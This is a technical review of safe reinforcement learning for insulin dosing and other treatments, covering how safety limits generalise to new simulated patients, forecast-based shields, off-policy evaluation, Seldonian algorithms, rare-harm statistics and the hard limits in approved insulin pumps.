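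## Do limits kept in training hold for new patients?

An average constraint covers only the patients in the training data. If a new patient responds more strongly to insulin, the same policy can cause more hypoglycaemia than its limit allows. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured this effect in simulated people with diabetes.

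### The simulator and the eight algorithms

The simulator belongs to the UVA/Padova family, which uses differential equations to describe how the body absorbs food, distributes insulin and uses glucose. It simulates ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who differ in weight, insulin sensitivity and other traits that the policy cannot observe. Each patient has three versions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one.

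Every five minutes, the policy recommends a bolus (a single dose of insulin) and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, either of which can be zero. The pump delivers background insulin at a preset rate. The simulator itself rejects any bolus when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, requires an hour between boluses and allows at most eight a day. Even the study's "unshielded" policies therefore had some hard limits.

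All eight training algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, limit an average cost. The cost increases as glucose falls below 70 mg/dL or rises above 180, and increases faster below 54 and above 250. The limit of 100 per simulated day seems loose. At a steady 60 mg/dL, the cost is 0.525. If the simulator adds this once every five minutes, a patient could spend almost 16 hours a day at 60 without reaching the limit.

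Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one patient, in one-day episodes. For each algorithm, they trained one policy for every combination of three diabetes types and three age groups, which gave nine policies per algorithm and 72 in all. They repeated the training with three random seeds. They then ran each policy for seven simulated days on the nine other patients of the same age group and diabetes type, with no further training.

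### The fall in time in range

The main measure is *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Under CPO it fell from 87.3% for the training patients to 76.7% for the new ones, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. Six other algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, trained poorly and reached only 36.7% even on its training patients. Both sets of figures come from seven-day runs, so the longer test does not explain the fall.

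The comparison reports clinical measures instead of the cost, so these results do not directly show that the policies exceeded their cost limit. Kwon and colleagues treat a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. The risk index measures how far glucose is above or below a healthy level. Every algorithm except PCPO met both requirements on the training patients and missed both on the new ones.

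### How far does training on one patient explain the fall?

Training on one patient probably explains much of why the limits fail for new patients. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and a new patient's by 60. A dose of 2.5 units lowers the first patient's glucose from 200 to 100, but the second's from 200 to 50. The policy never encounters a patient like the second during training. Its inputs include the current glucose trend and the insulin still active, but no record of how the patient responded to earlier doses.

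The study has no comparison with policies trained on several patients, so it cannot show how much of the fall is due to training on only one. Kwon and colleagues chose a single patient to imitate the scarcity of patient data. They argue that this forces a policy to learn general dynamics, but the results give little support to that argument.

Varied training may not fully solve the problem. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, trained simulated robots while varying gravity, friction and mass, then tested them on values outside the training range. Several standard algorithms became erratic even though they received the true values as inputs, and others stayed safe mainly by achieving less. In the diabetes study, however, the new patients come from the same small population as the training patients,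 so training on several patients might have covered most of the differences between them.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, could test this more directly. It uses simulators built from records of sepsis and synthetic records of low blood pressure. It compares policies trained for one patient, for a cluster of similar patients and for a whole population, and reports that the degree of personalisation materially affects performance. But each patient's simulator learns from that patient's record alone, so some of the apparent differences between patients may be estimation errors.

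### A shield with a personal forecast

To protect new patients without retraining the policy, Kwon and colleagues added a look-ahead shield that forecasts glucose for the next two hours. The forecaster first learns a set of typical glucose responses from simulated records. For each patient, it then finds the mixture of these responses that best fits recent readings:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \|Gw - y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

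Here $G$ contains the typical responses' predictions for recent periods, $y$ the changes that occurred, and $w$ the weights. The term with $\lambda$ discourages extreme weights. Suppose one typical response is a fall of 20 mg/dL after a bolus and another is a fall of 60. If the patient's glucose recently fell by 50, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would fit.

When the current glucose reading is 80 mg/dL or higher, the shield pairs each of the policy's most probable boluses with every possible meal size and forecasts the result. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180. These thresholds are stricter than the clinical limits of 70 and 180. When the reading is below 60, the shield does not use the forecast. It penalises all boluses and promotes a rescue snack of about 15 g of carbohydrate.

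The gap between 80 and 70 is a margin for forecast errors. If $\widehat{BG}_\tau$ is the forecast at time $\tau$ and $BG_\tau$ is the true glucose, the safety theorem assumes that

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\max_{\tau}\,\big(\widehat{BG}_\tau - BG_\tau\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

In words, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high over the next two hours. By the theorem, if the margin equals $\varepsilon$, an action the shield permits keeps glucose at or above 70 with the same probability. The proof subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the lowest forecast value. For example, if that value is at least 80 and the forecast is at most 10 too high, true glucose is at least 70. A similar argument covers the upper limit of 180.

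### Is a margin of 10 mg/dL enough?

Kwon and colleagues justify the 10 mg/dL margin as about twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error, which was 4.4 mg/dL on held-out simulated days. In their appendix, they also report much larger average errors by patient group, on a test set they describe as unseen. For type 1 diabetes, the average error was 30.0 in children, 16.3 in adolescents and 12.8 in adults. The average error exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. They do not reconcile the two sets of figures.

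If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 30 mg/dL would make the forecast more than 10 mg/dL too high about 40% of the time. For the adults, the figure would be 27%. These figures are for a single moment, and the chance of at least one such error within two hours is higher. For a child with type 1 diabetes, the theorem would therefore guarantee safety with a probability of at most 60%.

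Fitting the mixture to each patient lowered the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with using a fixed mixture for each type of diabetes.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers actions that the shield permits. The shield lowers the logits of all other actions by 5, 10 or 15, with the amount chosen separately for each algorithm. Because this penalty is finite, the policy can still select those actions.

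The penalty can also push the policy towards actions that the shield hasn't checked. Suppose the shield checks the most likely boluses, which have a combined probability of 97%, and skips the rest, which have 3%. If the forecast flags every checked bolus and the penalty is 5, the probability of choosing a skipped one rises from 3% to 82%. A separate rule limits this danger by discouraging larger boluses when glucose is between 70 and 180, but it does not apply above 180.

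The shield can also fail when a patient's glucose is already high. The forecast period starts at the present, so at 220 mg/dL every action the shield checks breaks the upper threshold and receives the same penalty, whether it would lower glucose gently or cause a dangerous low. Unless the software treats this case separately, the shield can't distinguish a sensible correction from an overdose when large doses are most likely.

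When glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield pauses its forecasts and relies on the policy. Kwon and colleagues found that small errors in this range made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending snacks. The simulator still rejects boluses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, but the theorem does not cover this range, where a patient is close to hypoglycaemia or already has it.

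The shield also uses the forecasts that the theorem relies on to choose among actions. Suppose ten candidate actions would all take glucose to just under 70, and each forecast has a 5% chance of being more than 10 too high. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one action passes, and any action that passes is unsafe. Errors for the same patient tend to go in the same direction, so the real risk would lie between 5% and 40%. To keep the risk at or below 5% whatever the pattern of errors, the designer could require each of the ten forecasts to be more than 10 too high at most 0.5% of the time.

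### Gains by type of diabetes

Despite these gaps, the shield improved time in range in most tests. The last three columns of the table give the change for new patients in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients, no shield | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
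| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points in the study's abstract are the two largest of the 24. Both were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where shielded CPO reached 95%. In type 1 diabetes, the average gain across all eight algorithms was 4.5 points.

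Some of these figures are uncertain. RCPO's gain of 12.7 points has a standard deviation of 10.5 across the three seeds. CRPO's gain of 11.8 points depends on a shielded result with a standard deviation of exactly zero, which suggests a single run. In a separate test that again assumed full compliance, CPO gained an average of 3.5 points across the three types of diabetes, less than half the 7.8 that the table implies.

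In the same test, shielded CPO kept glucose in range 80.8% of the time when patients accepted half of the recommendations, down from 83.4% when they accepted all of them.

For patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, the shield made glucose more variable under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue snacks, which raise glucose suddenly. They consider the extra variability an acceptable trade-off for escaping a dangerous low.

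The forecasting shield helped PCPO little because it starts from the actions to which the policy assigns the highest probability. If these are all poor, reordering them can't produce good treatment. Among patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, a simpler shield that overrides the policy with fixed rules raised PCPO's time in range from 43.0% to 47.3%, while the forecasting shield raised it to 45.4%.

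### What happens when a shield enforces one limit in isolation

The simpler shield responds to the current state without forecasting. It forces a snack and blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It also blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling. When glucose is above 250, it forces a correction dose only if less than 2 units of earlier insulin remain active.

The table compares the two shields in new patients with type 1 diabetes. The event rates and time in range do not add up to 100%, so the event rates are not simply shares of time. The time-in-range figures come from the study's appendix and differ slightly from those in its main results.

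| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Hypoglycaemic events | Hyperglycaemic events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecast | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, forecast | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

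The fixed rules cut hypoglycaemia under CPO from 12.4% to 1.8%, but under PPO-Lagrangian they raised hyperglycaemia from 2.0% to 14.2%. The easiest ways to avoid low glucose are to give less insulin and more sugar, and both raise glucose later. The rule for high glucose doesn't act until glucose reaches 250 mg/dL, far above the clinical limit of 180. Its correction dose can then lower glucose so much that it triggers another snack, so glucose swings up and down.

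A hospital that audited only hypoglycaemia would have preferred the fixed rules, which produced fewer episodes than the forecasting shield under all eight algorithms. The same problem can arise with any pair of opposite harms, such as too little and too much fluid in sepsis. A designer who tightens the limit on one harm needs to measure the opposite harm, and preferably limit it too.

The ranking of the shields also depends on how the risk index weighs low glucose against high glucose. The index gives readings of 50 and 250 mg/dL the same score, about 22. A doctor who feared a seizure that night might not consider them equally risky, since very low glucose can cause harm within minutes. The fixed rules gave slightly more time in range than no shield under CPO and clearly less under PPO-Lagrangian.

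The comparison does not show that every rule-based system fails. The fixed rules imitate a pump feature that interrupts insulin when glucose is low, but in the simulator the background insulin keeps running. The two shields also start their rescues at different glucose levels, 70 and 60, so forecasting may not explain the whole difference in results. With the forecasting shield, hyperglycaemic events in type 1 diabetes rose slightly under four of the eight algorithms, although Kwon and colleagues report a fall under all eight.

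### Fitting the limit to the patient

A fixed margin of 10 mg/dL is too narrow for some patients and needlessly wide for others. In their robot study, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues adjust the margin with *conformal prediction*, which calculates it from the errors of recent forecasts. With 99 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the basic method uses the 95th smallest error as the margin. For diabetes, this might give a margin of 8 mg/dL for a predictable adult and 35 mg/dL for a child whose glucose is hard to forecast.

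The basic method assumes that the next error resembles past ones. A fever could violate that assumption by suddenly making the patient resistant to insulin. An adaptive version widens the margin as errors grow, but only after the first bad forecasts.

The theorem in the robot study limits the average share of unsafe steps to

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the forecast's failure rate and $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. If $\delta$ is 2% and $\bar\epsilon$ is 5%, up to 6.9% of steps may be unsafe. This is an average over time, so all the unsafe steps could fall in the same night.

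Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, adapt the policy itself to each new case. In simulation, their method learns one cautious policy that is safe for every training case and a set of policies that are each nearly optimal for some of those cases. For a new case, it starts with the cautious policy and mixes in better ones as evidence accumulates, while keeping the expected cost within its limit. They prove that every policy used on the new case meets the limit with high probability.

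Ni and Kamgarpour's proof assumes that a single policy exists that is safe for all possible cases, with some margin. In diabetes, a dose low enough for the most insulin-sensitive child may leave a resistant adult with dangerously high glucose, so no such policy may exist unless the designer first divides patients into groups. The limit also still applies only to an average. They tested the method in a gridworld, a simple maze-like environment, not on patient models.

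Other researchers personalise the dose without this kind of guarantee. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an adviser for people who inject insulin several times a day and measure their own glucose. The paper tests it on 101 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes and 101 with type 2, a larger population than the one used to test the diabetes shield.

### What simulated patients cannot show

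The new patients in the diabetes study are simulated with the same equations as the training patients, and only the parameters differ. The team created the type 2 patients by rescaling the same 30 people, with more weight, more insulin resistance and some remaining insulin production, so they are not a separate sample. A forecaster trained on output from these equations has a much easier task than one that must predict a real person's glucose.

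The policies also receive the time and size of the next planned meal, which a real system would often lack. In the main tests, patients accept every recommendation that passes the simulator's rules. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and say that real-world use would require validation with clinical data and prospective trials.

The simulator models glucose but not the injuries that extreme glucose causes. It ends a simulated day early for low glucose only when the level drops below 10 mg/dL, long after a real person would have lost consciousness. A patient who spends an hour at 30 mg/dL and then recovers loses the same amount of time in range as one who spends an hour at 69 mg/dL.

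## How much data does it take to show that a limit is kept?

In a simulator, researchers can run a policy for a thousand days and count how often it breaks a limit. Hospital records show only what happened under doctors' decisions, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened under the policy. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a model on the records to predict the policy's results.

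### Importance sampling

Each patient's weight compares how likely the policy and the doctors were to choose the treatments in that patient's record:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability of the recorded treatment and $\pi_\beta$ is the doctors'. The usual estimate of the policy's value is the weighted average of the patients' returns $G_i$:

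$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

To estimate how often the policy would break a limit, evaluators replace the return with the patient's total cost.

For example, suppose doctors made one dosing decision for each of 100 similar patients, giving 20 a high dose and 80 a low dose. The policy would give the high dose 80% of the time.

| Recorded dose | Patients | Survivors | Weight per patient |
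|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 18 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| Low | 80 | 64 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

The estimated survival under the policy is (4 × 18 + 0.25 × 64) / (4 × 20 + 0.25 × 80), or 88%, compared with 82% under the doctors. This estimate depends mostly on the 20 patients who received the high dose. One more death among them would lower it by 4 points, while one more death in the low-dose group would lower it by 0.25 points.

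The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 100² / (20 × 4² + 80 × 0.25²), or about 31, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 31 patients treated under the policy.

Longer courses of treatment need much more data, because the ratios multiply. Suppose a policy always picks one particular dose in each state, and doctors choose that dose half the time. A patient whose doctor departed from the policy even once has a weight of zero. Over 14 decisions, only one patient in 16,384 would match the policy every time, so the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions would supply about one usable case. The estimated survival would be 100% or 0%, depending on whether that patient lived. If doctors chose the policy's dose 80% of the time, 4.4% of patients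 would match, or about 750.

Every record can be used to test a policy that copies doctors exactly, but such a policy would not improve on their care. The more a policy departs from what doctors usually do, the fewer records can be used to test it, as den Hengst and colleagues found with their ventilation policies.

Evaluators also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities. If doctors gave a treatment to 2% of similar patients but the estimate is 1%, the weight doubles. Dividing by the total weight adds a further bias, which shrinks only as usable records accumulate. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* calls this weighted estimate unbiased, but only the version that divides by the number of patients is.

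### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each treatment in each state, assuming that the policy makes every later decision. It repeats this update over the recorded decisions until the values settle:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

The present treatment $a$ comes from the record, but the next treatment $a'$ comes from the policy. The policy's overall value is its value averaged over patients' first states.

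Suppose dose A sends half of patients to state X and half to state Y. In X the policy gives a high dose, which 70% of recorded patients survived. In Y it gives a low dose, which 90% survived. The method estimates 80% survival for dose A, even if everyone who received the high dose in X had arrived there after some other first dose. It can therefore combine parts of different patients' records, whereas importance sampling needs patients whose treatment matches the policy at every step.

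This works only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. As in training, the values for treatments missing from the records are extrapolations, and the result does not show that they are.

Some studies skip this step and report the values the policy learned in training. Because training favours overestimated treatments, these values tend to be too high. In about 450 training runs on stroke records, they were 5 to 131 times larger than the results of fitted Q-evaluation (Rhee, 2026, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*).

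*Doubly robust* evaluation combines the two methods. For a single decision, it averages the following quantity over patients:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,Q(s_i,a) + w_i\,\big(r_i - Q(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the policy. The second corrects that prediction using the difference between the recorded and predicted results. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports this estimate alongside three others because the four have different weaknesses. The correction needs matching patients, so it can help little when the effective sample size is small.

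### How reliable are the estimates?

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, built a sepsis policy in which a language model proposes doses and a separate model picks among them. On MIMIC-III patients kept out of training, their doubly robust estimate put the policy's value 0.214 above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q-evaluation agreed, but both methods rely on fitted values, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The language model imitates doctors, and the evaluation had to replace fewer extreme ratios with a fixed limit (clipping) than it did for a policy that takes the dose with the highest estimated value. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that imitation does not guarantee that the records cover every dose the policy selects.

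Even with only two decisions per patient, few records may be usable. Rhee, of the company JLK, evaluated policies for choosing anti-clotting drugs in 44,894 stroke patients from Korean hospitals. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients. Rhee attributes this to a treatment that doctors had prescribed to only 2.5% of patients, and proposes a minimum of 10% for relying on importance sampling.

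The stroke policy's estimated advantage over doctors was 0.0101 under fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.0002), or about 6% of one point on a seven-level disability scale. Rhee then subtracted the part of the reward that the patient's condition at admission predicted, and the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

Rhee concludes that the original reward partly measured how ill patients were at admission. That alone should not have favoured either policy, because subtracting a number fixed at admission lowers both policies' true values by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the estimated difference changes, at least one estimate was wrong. But the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which may explain part of the fall.

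A simulator lets researchers compare such estimates with the results a policy actually achieves. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, trained insulin policies on records from 30 simulated patients and then tested them on the same patients. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate when the records kept the original decision times. When the team grouped the records into two-hour or four-hour blocks, the method predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician who had produced the records.

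Grouping records into time blocks can make a cause look like an effect. Suppose a nurse measures a glucose of 250 mg/dL at 1 p.m. and raises the insulin rate ten minutes later. If both events fall in the block from noon to 4 p.m., the usual method pairs the insulin change with readings from the previous block. The reading of 250 then looks like a result of the extra insulin. Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of cases in intensive-care records where an insulin change followed a glucose reading.

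Four-hour blocks are standard in sepsis research, including the AI Clinician. The simulated decisions came at random times, unlike real ones, so the size of the error in sepsis could be quite different. Still, of 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 regrouped their data into time blocks and 45 evaluated their policies only on past records.

More records of the same kind may not help much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation outside medicine. When all the records came from a single policy, the ranking from fitted Q-evaluation was useless (its correlations with the true ranking were −0.04 and −0.33), and the effective sample size fell to about 1.5 out of 500. Using records from several policies raised the effective sample size to about 57 for candidates that resembled those policies. This suggests that hospitals with different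 treatment habits could supply more useful evidence than one hospital with a larger database.

The highest value estimates can also come from the policies that are hardest to check. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) compares policies for ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Unrestricted policies had high estimated values and disagreed most with clinicians. Policies that imitated clinicians had lower values, and policies restricted to familiar treatments fell in between. The study's combined score is designed to favour this middle group, so a good score is not separate evidence of safety.

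### Choosing among 138,240 ventilation policies

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy still looks good when the evaluators change the reward. The study used 1,118 admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19 who needed a ventilator. The policy sets the share of oxygen in the air and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths (PEEP) every hour.

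The reward combined short-term measures of breathing with final outcomes such as death and length of stay. Nobody knows how much the short-term measures should count, so the team used six weightings from 0.25 to 8. They trained each policy under one weighting and evaluated it under the other five, which they call *cross off-policy evaluation*.

Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each. One policy chose the setting with the highest estimated value. The other could raise or lower oxygen or PEEP by only one step from the patient's current settings. This restriction prevents sudden jumps and keeps the policy closer to recorded care, but the team acknowledges that it can also block a large change that a rapidly deteriorating patient needs.

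Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in the first evaluation, and 9,635 of those (56%) still performed well under the other weightings. The team then inspected the best models by hand. One that had passed every numerical test was biased against a particular combination of high oxygen and fairly high PEEP, for no clear medical reason. Roggeveen and colleagues say this bias could disqualify the model from use.

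Cross off-policy evaluation detects policies that depend on one choice of reward, but it does not correct for luck. The test set had only about 335 admissions. If none of the 138,240 policies were better than the doctors and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 6,900 would pass the first evaluation. The second evaluation changes the reward but uses the same patients, so a policy that happened to suit those patients could pass again.

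Long admissions add to the difficulty. The average admission lasts 12.8 days, or about 307 hourly decisions. Even if doctors made the policy's choice 99% of the time, only about 15 of the 335 admissions (under 5%) would match it throughout. The team used an estimator that combines weighting with a model, which makes better use of partial matches but cannot replace the missing matches.

### The Seldonian approach

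An ordinary learning algorithm always returns a policy, however weak the evidence. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose algorithms that can return none. They call them *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. Each must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ is positive if that policy is unsafe. The probability is over the random draw of the data. If $\delta$ is 5% and 100 hospitals each run the algorithm on their own records, on average at most five will get an unsafe policy.

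The standard design splits the data in two. *Candidate selection* uses the first part to find a policy that is expected to perform well and seems likely to be safe. The *safety test* uses the second part to calculate a cautious upper bound on the policy's harm. Because the test uses separate data, a policy that looked safe by luck in the first part has no advantage in the test. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital keeps its current treatment.

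The amount of data needed depends on how the test calculates its bound. Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients treated under a policy had a complication. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, gives a 95% upper bound of

$$0.02 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} = 0.059$$

The policy would fail a 5% limit, but it would pass under a *t*-test, which assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve and gives an upper bound of about 2.7%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that depend on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*.

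If the patients come from old records with importance weights of up to 4, the Hoeffding margin is four times as wide, and returning it to its original width takes 16 times as many patients.

### The simulated insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues used a quasi-Seldonian algorithm to adjust mealtime insulin for one simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The dose before each meal is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR} + \frac{\text{glucose} - 108}{CF}$$

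where $CR$ and $CF$ are personal settings. With a $CR$ of 10 and a $CF$ of 12.5, a 60 g meal at a glucose of 158 mg/dL calls for 6 + 4 = 10 units.

A doctor first proposes a range for each setting, and the calculator draws new values from those ranges every day. The algorithm looks for a smaller range that works better without increasing low blood sugar. The 27 candidate ranges were fixed in advance, so it tested each on all the data instead of splitting the data. Because it ran so many tests, it used a stricter confidence level for each, dividing the 5% risk by 28.

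In 200 trials with different random meals, the algorithm never returned a range that increased low blood sugar. Zero failures in 200 independent trials puts the failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The algorithm sometimes found a better range with one month of data, and always did with five months.

The comparison method picked the range with the highest estimated reward. That reward penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar for the same distance from the target, but with little data the method still often chose a range that increased low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data to be safe in at least 95% of trials, and the Seldonian algorithm began returning solutions frequently at roughly the same point. The safety test mainly helped by preventing changes before there was enough evidence for them.

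The task suits importance sampling unusually well. Each candidate range covered a quarter of the starting range, so about 19 of the first 75 days could be used to evaluate it. The settings also stayed the same all day, so each day involved a single decision. If the policy chose new settings at every meal, the estimate would require multiplying together the importance ratios from all the day's meals.

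Giving the algorithm more freedom can remove this advantage. A later Seldonian Toolkit tutorial, *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, let the search choose ranges of any size, and the search shrank the range until it held only a few days of data. Penalising small ranges did not fully solve the problem, so the developers fixed the size at a third of the original area.

### What the guarantee covers

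The insulin guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, the new range causes no more low blood sugar per day on average than the starting range. If the starting range is dangerous, an equally dangerous replacement still meets the guarantee. Because the measure is an average over time, one severe night may also not show up in it.

The guarantee also does not cover harms that nobody specified. The new ranges slightly increased the time with high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned no solution in any trial. This was correct, because every candidate either increased high blood sugar or lowered the expected reward.

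The doctor's original range, by contrast, is a hard constraint on the two settings, so the algorithm cannot leave it regardless of the data.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a policy treats $n$ patients and none of them suffers a certain harm. If the true rate is $p$ and the patients are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

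$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be 1 in 100 after 300 patients without harm. The table gives the approximate number of patients needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is below a limit.

| Limit | With no harm observed | With one case | With two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
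| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A *t*-test is useless if nobody in the sample was harmed, because the sample then has no variation and the test's upper bound on the harm rate is zero, even after only ten patients.

A policy that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 20,000, half the limit in the last row, the chance of seeing no harm in 30,000 patients is only 22%. In the other 78% of tests, the evaluators would need more patients to show that the policy meets the limit.

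These numbers assume that the policy itself treated the patients. If the data are old records, the effective sample size is a better guide than the number of patients, though only a rough one. If 0.21% of the records were usable, as in the stroke study, 30,000 effective cases would require about 14 million patients.

Counting decisions instead of patients does not solve the problem, because decisions about the same patient are not independent. Patients in the same hospital can also share risks, such as a faulty pump.

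A maximum dose needs no such sample, because a programmer can check the code that enforces it. For rare injuries, evaluators can sometimes test for a more common warning sign instead. Suppose a severe hypoglycaemic episode never occurs without a glucose reading below 54 mg/dL, and at most 1 in 100 patients with such a reading has a severe episode. If about 300 patients are treated and none has such a reading, this shows that the rate of such readings is below 1 in 100 patients, which implies a rate of severe episodes below 1 in 10,000. Both assumptions need support from other data and must still hold under the new policy. A policy that made glucose fall faster could leave patients less time to eat, so more of those with a low reading would have a severe episode.

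## What has been used with patients, and what do regulators require?

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a device that changes their insulin dose every few minutes without a doctor approving each change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. Engineers generally build these algorithms from equations for how insulin lowers glucose, not by reinforcement learning on hospital records. Even so, automated insulin delivery is the clearest working example of hard limits on a controller that adapts to its patient.

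### Hard limits in insulin pumps

In December 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ, the first stand-alone controller designed to work with separately approved sensors and pumps. Control-IQ predicts glucose half an hour ahead and stops the background insulin if the prediction is below 70 mg/dL. Above 180 mg/dL, it may add a correction dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the dose it calculates.

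The 60% cap gives some protection against a wrong sensor reading. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 250 when the true level is 180. A full correction to 110 would take 2.8 units and lower the true level to 40. The capped dose of 1.7 units would lower it to about 95.

Some controllers can only withhold insulin. FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for devices that suspend and resume the pump at specified glucose thresholds. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) clears Medtronic's predictive version, which stops the pump before glucose is low. Acting early matters because stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body.

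A controller also needs a fallback for when the sensor fails. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA documents, the Omnipod 5 pump delivers no more than its preprogrammed background rate after 20 minutes without sensor data, and returns to full automation when it receives a valid reading. This avoids both stopping insulin, which could lead to ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and continuing the last automated rate, which may now be too high. But the preprogrammed rate may be unsafe if the person's settings are wrong. The system that FDA (2025) cleared in December also has a manual mode, in which the algorithm is off.

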